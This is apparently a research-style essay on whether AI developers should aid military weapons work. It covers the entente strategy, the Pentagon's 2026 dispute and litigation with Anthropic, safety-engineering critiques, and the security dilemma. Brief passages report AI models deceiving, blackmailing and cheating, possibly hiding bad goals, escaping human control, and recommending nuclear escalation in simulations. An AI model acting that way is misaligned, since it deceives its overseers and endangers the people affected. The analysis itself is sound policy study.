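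The premise holds in a narrower form. Western restraint won't stop rivals from getting powerful AI, though denying them advanced chips and models can slow them. A democracy that expects a rival to have powerful AI in five years rather than two still needs a defence. However, the narrower premise doesn't justify selling the rival advanced chips or models on the grounds that it would get them anyway. It also supports military work by the industry as a whole more strongly than by any single company, since competitors a few months behind could replace one firm that refused the Pentagon, but nobody could quickly replace them all.

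### A race that nobody wins

Max Tegmark, who runs an AI safety research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the strategy in the month it appeared. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argues that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. In an arms race, by contrast, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He considers AGI a suicide race because he expects engineers to learn how to build it before they learn how to control it. If the West races, he says, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

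His evidence is mostly that nobody has found a solution. He thinks training models not to say harmful things may only teach them to hide bad goals, and he challenges companies to publish a plan for controlling systems that combine language models with memory and other tools. Amodei concedes much of this. He lists deception, blackmail and cheating among behaviours researchers have already seen, and he accepts that AI could threaten humanity. But he denies that theory alone shows that disaster is inevitable or even probable, because neat predictions about how AI will behave have so often failed.

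Some invented numbers help to show how much depends on this disagreement. Let *c* be the chance that people keep control of AI, and *r* the chance that an autocracy comes to dominate the world if they do. Treating the two disasters as equally bad, the chance of ending in one of them is:

(1 − c) + c × r

Suppose that *c* is 95% if neither side races, and that *r* is 60% if only the rival races and 20% if both sides race or neither does. The table compares two views of how likely people are to keep control in a race.

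| | 70% chance of control in a race | 10% chance of control in a race |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides race | 44% | 92% |
| Only the rival races | 72% | 96% |
| Neither side races | 24% | 24% |
| Chance of the rival also holding back that would justify holding back | above 58% | above 6% |

On both views, the coalition does better by racing than by being the only one to stop. Tegmark's pessimism about control does not overturn this part of the case for an entente, but it does change the value of an agreement. People who think control is unlikely should try diplomacy even if it is unlikely to succeed, since racing would improve their prospects by only 4 points. People who think control is likely can reasonably want better than even odds that China will stop.

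Tegmark's proposal for getting both sides to stop relies on self-interest. Each country would allow "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals. It would forbid AGI until developers could prove quantitatively that it was safe, as makers of jet engines must. Washington and Beijing already regulate drugs and aircraft for their own reasons, he notes, and could later harmonise their AI standards and press other countries to adopt them. The weakness is that a government will ban AGI out of self-interest only if it shares his doubts about control. A more optimistic government would see its rival's ban as a chance to gain an advantage.

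His argument also covers less military work than it seems to. He classes today's military AI as tool AI, because commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons. A developer could accept everything he says about AGI, stay out of the race to build it, and keep helping the Pentagon design missiles.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a danger that exists even if AI stays under human control. It criticizes *Adolescence* for never mentioning the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another, which arms in response. Amodei's reasoning makes the problem worse. He doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against powerful AI, which might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. A Chinese leader who believed him would have a strong reason to race, or even to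 attack before the coalition's lead became decisive. Amodei also hopes to help dissidents topple dictators, which would do little to reassure that leader.

Defenders can reply that China wants powerful AI whatever Americans publish, and that the incentives offered to it provide a peaceful way out. China's responses to American chip controls are better evidence than either side's reasoning. The coalition's form could also matter. Belfield argues that a single project run by the United States, its allies and private companies would be safer, less adversarial and harder to misuse than separate corporate or national projects. The last phase of his plan is to make agreements with adversaries.

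### How long a lead lasts

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must drop oversight to win the AI race. He points to the American vice-president, JD Vance, who warned in Paris in 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. He also points to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed but Congress did not enact. Its supporters said that without it the United States would lose to China. OpenAI and Google also cited competition with China in their advice to the government on AI policy that year.

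Abiri argues that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if three things are true: a lead lasts, regulation slows innovation a lot, and racing ahead improves security overall. He rejects all three. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so speed gained very little time. Abiri also thinks good rules often help companies, though much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, which is only a loose guide to AI. Without oversight, he expects more cyberattacks and disinformation soon, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually AI that nobody controls.

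Much of this criticism does not apply to Amodei, who wants compulsory outside testing of the strongest models and government power to block dangerous ones. It applies better to companies and politicians who repeat his warnings about China but leave out his call for testing. Critics also accuse his own company, Anthropic, of self-interest. According to The Decoder, some say it stokes fear to limit competition, and others point to its Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir.

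The finding about short leads applies to Amodei's argument, because he estimates the American lead over China at six to 12 months, a sixth to a third of the three years in his comparison with swordsmen. He has two answers. The first is that the number of copies of a model a country can run matters as well as the model's quality. Benchmarks compare the best model on each side, but a country with far fewer chips can run far fewer copies, whether for designing drones or defending networks. The second is what he calls a "runaway advantage", in which each generation of AI helps to build the next, so even a small lead grows.

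The chip figures solidly support the answer about numbers, as long as the controls hold. A runaway lead is much more speculative. Followers can use AI to build AI too, so the gap widens only if the leader gains more from doing this than followers gain from their own efforts plus whatever they copy or steal. If the gap did widen, the argument would depend far more on the third premise. A coalition with a permanent lead would need its governments to stay accountable indefinitely, and no outside power would be strong enough to check them if they did not.

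## The case for letting an elected government decide on lawful military use

Under the entente strategy, companies have to judge which governments will use AI well. The Pentagon and its supporters think a company should not make that judgement about its own government. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws and pays for the weapons, and courts can stop officials who break the law. A company that sells to the armed forces and keeps a say over how they use its product takes part in military decisions without being elected or answering to the public for the results. On this view, a developer should make sure its customer is the lawful government and leave the rest to officials. Citizens have authorised the company's help with building a weapon through their representatives, so the company has no harm to screen for beyond what the law already forbids.

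Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, welcomed the Pentagon's court victory in September 2026 by saying that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. MeriTalk also reported that the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that a vendor can endanger an operation without intending sabotage, because it can withhold or alter technology that troops depend on.

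WTOP News' *Pentagon's chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026) describes examples Michael gave on a podcast in March. In one, the military has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at. In another, a laser destroys drones over a base while its soldiers sleep. Michael wanted a "reliable, steady partner" for such work. These are the government's best cases, because the weapon fires at a machine and waiting for a person could get people killed, but they do much less to justify a system that chooses human targets in a city.

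### The dispute with Anthropic

Most of this account comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, from March 2025. By January 2026 its own usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, so Anthropic had apparently agreed to looser terms than its public help page describes. The policy had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

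In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace every restriction with permission for "all lawful uses", including by contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two bans. On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government, to get Claude without the limits.

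Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In his statement, he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he boasted of Anthropic's work for the armed forces. He said the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He objected to mass domestic surveillance because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was narrower. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable and proper oversight did not exist. He had offered to work with the department on reliability, but it had not accepted.

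Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said the company accepted 98% or 99% of the uses the department wanted (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). The two sides were therefore much closer than their language suggests. Neither claimed that faster American weapons research was harmful in itself, and both gave weight to nationality, since Anthropic's surveillance ban protected only Americans.

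On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The Pentagon went on to use Claude in the war with Iran. Just over an hour after Trump's order, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that military contractors could do no business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two separate statutes. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

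Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September.

### Why the courts disagreed

Congress wrote Section 3252 of the military code, the first statute Hegseth used, out of concern about attacks through the Pentagon's technology suppliers. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as a law against covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She reasoned that if stubborn bargaining made a supplier an adversary, the limits Congress placed on the power would mean nothing.

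The D.C. Circuit applied Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the law's definition covers "any person" and includes the words "otherwise manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to do certain tasks, whatever its motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

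| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No for the majority, yes for Henderson |
| Free speech | Officials retaliated for public criticism | The department acted on a refused contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice beforehand | Prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |
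| Outcome | Anthropic won | The government won, 2–1 |

The rulings are compatible on the statutes. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the appeals court did not dispute that Section 3252 needs a bad motive or that Anthropic had none. The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin was also judging the posts by Trump and Hegseth that attacked "woke" ideology and "arrogance", which made retaliation easier to see. But the formal papers she relied on also included complaints that Anthropic had aired the dispute in the press.

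The two courts also disagreed about how likely Claude was to fail when the military used it. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contract through training, so officials could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage". He cited requests from government users that Claude had refused. Lin had examined what seems to be one of those cases, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem.

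Lin found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts on military systems, and could not alter or switch off a model once the department had installed it. The department and its cloud providers also tested each new model before installation. Government lawyers did not dispute any of this, and it resolves the worry that a company might shut off a model during a battle. It resolves Katsas's concern less fully, because training can make a model refuse in situations that no test covered. Every supplier's model carries that risk, though, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" system. The appeals court only had to ask whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, which is much easier to show than that it was correct.

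Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, with the request still pending, the administration urged the full court to refuse it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In the meantime, contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work but may use it elsewhere, and other agencies may keep buying it.

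### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. His January memo makes the lawful-use clause a condition of every new AI contract, so the companies that replace Anthropic on classified networks have to accept it. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reported that 90% of the department's classified AI workload had already moved away from Anthropic by 10 September. In October Michael ruled out the company's return, according to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*.

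The clearest example of a replacement agreement is the one OpenAI announced within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", yet it says it excluded several uses, including almost the same two over which Anthropic lost its contract. In a memo leaked to the press, Amodei told his staff that the deal's safety measures were "safety theater". He has a point if OpenAI's exclusions only repeat existing law, because they will then disappear whenever the law changes. If they go further than the law, the department accepted from OpenAI a limit that it treated as a danger when it came from Anthropic.

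OpenAI runs its own safety filters, which also give it more technical control than Anthropic had over an installed model. Under Katsas's definition of manipulation, those filters could make OpenAI a supply chain risk too. The Pentagon told CBS News that it had agreed in principle to both of Anthropic's restrictions, so the dispute may have been less about the two restricted uses than about who would make the final decision on what they covered.

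Michael's latest explanation is broader. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic began trading at a value of almost $2 trillion, he told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his complaint that Anthropic's terms forbid use for battlefield management and "weapons development". He then asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers".

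Both bans appear in Anthropic's general usage policy. But the rehearing petition states that Anthropic had agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, which would have let the department use Claude for weapons design. The parties never signed that contract, so Michael may have been describing the older terms. Either way, he was treating weapons development as ordinary business that any supplier must be ready to support. On that view, the danger is that a developer will refuse, and the added capability an American weapons programme gains never counts as a harm.

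### What "lawful" leaves open

The argument from elected authority is about who should decide, not whether the decision does harm. A government can lawfully start a foolish war, and the weapons a company helped design will kill the same number of people whether or not the legislature approved. The argument supports letting officials, rather than a supplier, weigh that danger.

The law also rules out very few weapons. American law forbids developing biological and chemical weapons, but the government may build nuclear warheads, missiles, bombers and armed drones. An "all lawful uses" clause therefore does little to limit military uplift. Khlaaf raised the same objection when OpenAI rewrote its policy in 2024, and what was then one company's rule has since become a standard procurement term.

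There is a different gap in the law on surveillance. Amodei told CBS News that analysing purchased personal data in bulk "actually isn't illegal" and had never been useful before AI. Defenders of the Pentagon can answer that Congress should close the gap, since a company has no mandate to write privacy law. That is a good long-term answer, but until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal may be the only thing stopping a practice that voters have never had a chance to consider.

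On autonomous weapons, the executive will write many of the rules. Michael said the military was still developing procedures for different levels of autonomy, so a company that agrees today to all lawful uses is also agreeing to whatever those procedures later permit. Courts may not be much of a check either, since judges are most reluctant to intervene in wartime, when a supplier would most want them to. The D.C. Circuit resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that when the court refused to suspend the designation in April, it cited the burden of managing the department's AI supply "during an active military conflict".

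Lin's ruling is evidence on the other side, because it shows a court can still find against the Pentagon. But at her hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when she asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. A supplier can't know what it is agreeing to if the government is unsure of the limits.

### Whether a supplier may refuse

Nobody in the litigation disputes that the department may choose its suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another one. The difficulty arises when a company wants to sell and also set conditions. Forces that have built their systems around a model can't easily replace it in a crisis, so a condition that looked harmless at signing may matter a lot later. Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real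 time for an exception to one of the bans. If so, the arrangement would not have worked in his missile example. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. She also describes the ban as covering *lethal* autonomous warfare, which arguably wouldn't include shooting down an unmanned missile.

When Anthropic refused to allow autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, it was acting partly like an aircraft manufacturer that warns against flying its plane in a storm, because it knows how its models fail better than the buyer does. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's reply that the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". This is a fair reason for the Pentagon to hear the warning and then buy from someone else. Anthropic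 had no comparable expertise behind its ban on domestic surveillance. Its objection was mainly moral and political, so the complaint that nobody elected it has more force there.

None of this justifies punishing a company for refusing. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for barring contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, at least ten times the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon contract. Henderson thought that, after the ruling, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. When refusing costs that much, other companies' decisions to sign are poor evidence that they thought the terms were safe.

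A defender could argue that Congress passed the Defense Production Act, so an elected government may sometimes compel a company to help. Hegseth never used that power, and no court has decided whether it would let him remove a model's safeguards. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed briefs for Anthropic, according to the Clearinghouse's docket, so military experience doesn't settle the question in the government's favour either.

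### A developer in a rival state

Suppose a Chinese engineer applies the Pentagon's argument to China. China's government is lawful, Chinese law permits the missile it wants, and no private company should put its own preferences ahead of the state's. If lawful authority is what matters, the engineer should help, and has no more reason to screen that help for harm than OpenAI has in the United States. Americans could still call the missile a threat to them, but they could not say the engineer had done anything wrong. The rule would be consistent, with every developer serving its own government, but weapons programmes everywhere would speed up and no developer would consider the danger.

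Defenders of the Pentagon's position will reply that it applies only to elected governments. China's rulers do not answer to voters, so their orders lack the authority of a president's, and a Chinese engineer may refuse them. Most Americans would surely admire a Chinese developer who refused to help track the Uyghurs. But this reply makes the case depend on accountability, which varies by degree and can weaken. A company would then have reason to examine how independent the courts are, what the legislature learns about military programmes, and whether officials punish their critics. It would be judging the government's conduct, which the Pentagon's position was supposed to prevent.

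Michael's complaint about Claude's values makes the comparison with China more awkward. Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’* reports that he told CNBC in March that a company's "policy preference", built into a model, would "pollute the supply chain". The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* compares the administration's wider campaign against "woke AI" with Beijing's political control of Chinese models. The likeness is real but limited, because Anthropic sued its own country's defence ministry, won in one court, kept selling to nearly everyone else and listed its shares. It is hard to imagine a Chinese AI company doing the same to the People's Liberation Army. This difference is probably the best evidence that American institutions deserve more deference than Chinese ones, but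 it exists only because a supplier refused the government and a judge backed the supplier.

The Pentagon's view by itself also gives a developer no guidance about foreign customers. A British or Saudi ministry is not part of an American company's government, so the company would have to follow Washington's choice of partners. Stan reported that Michael has already suggested export controls could keep AI companies in line. Under such a system, the US government would decide both how its own forces may use a model and which foreign forces may have one.

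## The case for treating weapons uplift as dangerous whoever receives it

People who hold the actor-neutral position think that speeding up any state's weapons program is dangerous. They argue that unreliable models endanger soldiers and civilians whichever army uses them, that a harm is still a harm when a friend does it, and that even a peaceful state's new weapons can frighten other states into arming. These arguments rely on different evidence, and some of them would still let a company help some states. The entente strategy and the Pentagon's position, by contrast, both allow a developer to help its own government build weapons, either because democracies will probably use them better or because elected officials have the right to decide.

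### Unreliable models in any army

The safety argument is that an army using a model to pick targets will sometimes attack the wrong people, even if its commanders mean to obey the law. Estimating risk by multiplying uplift by the chance of harmful use leaves out these accidents. They depend more on the model and how well the army tests it than on the army's nationality.

Heidy Khlaaf, the engineer who criticised OpenAI's 2024 rule change, developed this argument in two papers after joining the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the technology industry. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that attention to CBRN weapons has hidden a use of AI that already kills civilians, namely intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR).

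Their main evidence comes from Gaza, where the Israeli military used systems called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy to help choose targets from personal data. They link these systems to a large civilian death toll. They acknowledge that none of the three is a foundation model, the general-purpose kind that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, but they treat the systems as a precedent and describe companies offering foundation models for similar work. One proposal would have used images from OpenAI's DALL-E to help Pentagon computers find targets. Primer Technologies, a defence contractor, advertised software that writes targeting reports from open-source intelligence, which is full of rumour and deliberate deception.

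Khlaaf and colleagues think commercial models could spread these abilities because developers train them on personal information scraped from the web or bought from brokers. Attackers can recover some of it by querying a finished model, without having its weights, so export rules that cover only weights or computing power would not stop them. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but almost no model had reached that level when the paper came out. The argument from personal data is the weakest part of the paper. It shows that models can leak data and that targeting uses such data, but it gives no example of an army taking a target from a commercial model's training set, and an army that can intercept phone calls would rarely need to.

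The lack of attention to military uses is easier to confirm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Amazon's safety framework covers CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research, a list that omits targeting. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) calls military applications an important part of AI safety governance but excludes them from its study.

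Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", meaning that they have kept the vocabulary of safety engineering but weakened its standards, which lets armies adopt AI faster. Their benchmark is the nuclear industry. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the Hiroshima bomb and thought Truman was right to use it, later devised methods for deciding how much risk a society should accept from a technology. He proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought that even in an arms race with the Soviet Union, engineers in a democracy should measure risks and let others decide how much risk is acceptable.

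Engineers turn such limits into failure rates they can test. Khlaaf and West list four "safety integrity levels". A system at the lowest level fails 1% to 10% of the times it has to act, and one at the highest fails 0.001% to 0.01%. Suppose a model has to recognise protected sites, such as hospitals, and 10,000 of them appear on lists of possible targets during a war. The model would miss 100 to 1,000 of them at the lowest level and at most about one at the highest. Khlaaf and West find no comparable figure in the developers' frameworks, which refer instead to preventing "large-scale catastrophe".

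Khlaaf and West make a similar complaint about the "safety case", which in engineering is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for one particular job. A safety case should show that a system meets a target someone has already set, but Google DeepMind's framework used safety cases to set its safety targets. Khlaaf and West say the Pentagon then made the same mistake as the developers. Its Task Force Lima, whose job was to work out how to evaluate foundation models for defence, looked at general capabilities instead of following established military safety practice. The task force ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experiments.

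Khlaaf and West also have better evidence from Gaza than the earlier paper. Israeli forces used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although such models handle Arabic poorly. The mistakes may have fed into the systems that recommend targets. To predict how many civilians a strike might affect, the military used an algorithm that counted mobile phones through nearby cell towers, which missed children without phones and people whose phone batteries had died.

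Both papers rely on press reports, official documents and conceptual analysis, and neither measures how often a model fails at a military task. They give good reason to doubt that anyone has shown these systems meet the old standards, but they don't establish how far short the systems fall. Other work supports the criticism that the new thresholds are weak. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes company thresholds as largely qualitative and finds that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" lack the numbers needed to enforce them consistently. According to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), OpenAI's framework allows the company to tolerate more danger when a competitor releases a comparable system. Neither finding shows that developers weakened their standards to win military customers.

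Khlaaf and West object that unelected technologists are deciding how many deaths are acceptable, a practice Starr considered a sign of autocracy. Emil Michael made almost the same complaint about Anthropic, but he wants the executive branch to decide, while Khlaaf and West want legislatures, courts and civil society to help set the limits.

Neither paper is fully neutral about who receives military AI, because both appeal to American interests. Khlaaf and West warn that lax standards could cost the United States its advantage over China, and the 2024 paper argues for keeping useful data and models from "adversaries". They advise the Pentagon to hold AI to the standards it applies to other military systems, and perhaps to keep military AI separate from commercial models. But the point about errors applies to every army, since a mistranslated phone call is just as dangerous to the caller whoever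 is listening.

The safety argument is strongest for targeting and command decisions, where an error can kill before anyone notices. It is much weaker for weapons research, because a bad missile design usually fails on a test range. An unreliable model can therefore still save engineers months. The argument also weakens as models improve and armies test them properly.

AI military advice in a crisis is another serious worry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI models in simulated conflicts recommended more aggressive action than human strategists, including nuclear escalation, often without a clear strategic reason. Simulations are a limited guide to war, and newer models may behave differently. But if rival governments both take advice from models that lean towards escalation, good intentions on one side will not remove the danger.

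### A harm done by a friend

The consistency argument applies however reliable models are. A developer that calls it harmful to help China with missiles is presumably thinking of the people those missiles might kill. American missiles kill people too, so the developer should count that harm as well, even if it thinks the war is just.

A company can count a harm without refusing to cause it, just as someone can believe that a strike is justified and still accept that it hurt people. In the invented missile example, the chance of harmful use was 5% for the home state and 30% for the rival. Under the consistency argument, the two percentages can differ as long as the company would revise either one in response to the same kind of evidence. But the company cannot put the home state's chance at zero, which it effectively does if it leaves its own government's weapons work out of its risk assessments.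 A recipient's good record would not justify help with chemical weapons, biological weapons or landmines, because the treaties on them treat some risks as "categorically intolerable", in the words of *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

A government can also use a company's warnings to argue for taking control. *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), an essay from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, points out that Anthropic helped build the case for treating frontier AI like a technology that needs non-proliferation controls. The US government then used the same logic to argue that it couldn't leave such a powerful technology to a private company. If AI is that dangerous, state control is one consistent response, so a company doesn't have to refuse its own government just to be consistent.

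### Whether a definition that includes intent is neutral

To apply the consistency argument, a company needs a definition of weapons help that doesn't depend on which country receives it. One candidate is Gupta and Reddie's definition of AI weaponization, which counts either the intent or the capability to cause physical, digital or psychological harm. It also covers systems that "materially facilitate" such harm by reducing the skill, time or resources required, which is close to what developers mean by uplift. To protect ordinary research, it includes only systems that can have this effect immediately or after inexpensive changes, so it excludes a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to identify military targets.

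Gupta and Reddie include intent in their definition to distinguish a terrorist group that misuses a system from a researcher who studies toxicology. A company could credit its own government with good intentions and a rival with bad ones, but good intentions cannot exempt a dangerous system, because either intent or capability is enough to meet the definition. Intent only adds cases, such as a weak model that someone deliberately uses to hurt people. An American officer who uses a model to guide a missile intends physical harm just as much as a Russian officer does, so the definition as written is actor-neutral.

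Gupta and Reddie also draw on international humanitarian law, the rules for conduct in war, because its rules cover the effects and use of weapons as well as their physical form. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. The duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm bind both sides in a war. But the law permits most conventional weapons. An accurate missile could pass a review in both Washington and Beijing, so a company that relied only on legality would have to help both governments or find another reason to refuse one of them. States also review their own weapons, as the United States does even though it has not ratified the protocol.

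The definition becomes less neutral when Gupta and Reddie explain how to enforce it. They want the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to design continuous tests of what systems can do, such as whether a model can propose a workable route to a toxic chemical or recognise targets when sensors are failing. The results would set American export thresholds, which restrict foreign buyers. Gupta and Reddie say that anyone who deploys or exports an advanced capability should have to show that it doesn't materially increase risk, but they describe no equivalent check on the Pentagon. They admit that writing from the United States may give them too state-centred a view of security. A company can use their definition to judge whether it is helping with a weapon, but it still has to decide which states may have that help.

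### When defence looks like a threat

Even reliable weapons in the hands of a peaceful state can make other states feel less safe. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is the classic account of this problem. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but the large navy Britain needed to protect its shipping could also threaten Germany's trade and colonies. When Germany built its own powerful navy before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Jervis agreed that the German navy was meant for use against Britain, but he thought the British often overlooked how threatening their own navy was.

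Jervis used two games to show when states can avoid this trap. In both, each state chooses whether to arm or hold back, but states rank the outcomes differently in one game than in the other.

| Outcome for a state | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | Best | Second |
| It arms and the other holds back | Second | Best |
| Both arm | Third | Third |
| It holds back and the other arms | Worst | Worst |

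In the Stag Hunt, each state would rather hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, each state does better by arming, whatever the other does, but cooperation becomes possible if they play repeatedly. Holding back alone is the worst outcome in both games, so the security dilemma is a reason for states to seek agreements and choose weapons that threaten others less, but not to disarm alone.

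Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when defence is easier than attack and when other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI, because a foreign observer can't easily tell whether a model that finds flaws in networks is protecting its owner's systems or preparing to break into someone else's. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. One of them might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems. The paper is mainly about a race to build AI that matches or surpasses people, so these warnings apply less to a ministry that uses today's models to sort documents.

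The security dilemma changes the result in the missile example. Helping the home state saved it 18 months and scored 9 units, well under the company's limit of 20. If the rival responds by finishing its own missile 12 months sooner, that adds 12 × 10 × 30% = 36 units, for a total of 45, and the home state's lead grows by six months instead of 18. The sale's expected score exceeds the limit once the chance of this response is above about 31%. These numbers are invented too, but a company that assumes no reaction is also guessing.

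*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) finds that arms races do not reliably cause war. The risk depends largely on the underlying rivalry, on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states are responding to each other or just modernising at the same time. The paper also cites Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, who thinks military AI spending is growing far too slowly to count as an arms race and that the competition looks more like an ordinary security dilemma. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole but accept that there could be one in military applications. Scharre's view does not undercut the actor-neutral argument, which needs only an ordinary security dilemma.

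### What happens if companies refuse everyone

If every American company refused military work, states with their own AI industries would carry on. Gupta and Reddie note that Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with American export controls. China would therefore keep most of its uplift, while a small country that depends on foreign software would lose much of its own. This unequal effect is a convincing objection to a blanket, one-sided refusal that covers conventional weapons. It is less convincing against a refusal by a single company, which a competitor can usually replace. Khlaaf and colleagues also suggest that states could build models solely for military use, though they warn that these would still make mistakes.

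Another reply is that states differ in how they use force. If democracies are less likely to start wars, the same missile is less dangerous in their hands, and uplift is not equally dangerous everywhere. But the security dilemma would remain, because it can arise even between two states that want peace when neither can be sure of the other's intentions. Montgomery's *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (2006) argues that states can safely reveal their motives only when others can tell offensive from defensive forces and neither type has the advantage. Dual-use AI rarely meets the first condition. Even if an American company is right to trust its government, a Chinese general has little reason to rely on that judgement.

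Deterrence is a better answer to the security dilemma. It aims to convince possible attackers that they would lose more than they gained by attacking, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains. If AI helps a country deter an invasion, a company that refuses to help could make war more likely. Jervis also thought that mutual deterrence eased the dilemma, because neither side could protect itself from the other. However, the same paper describes how the nuclear competition made deterrence unstable and led the superpowers to arms control.

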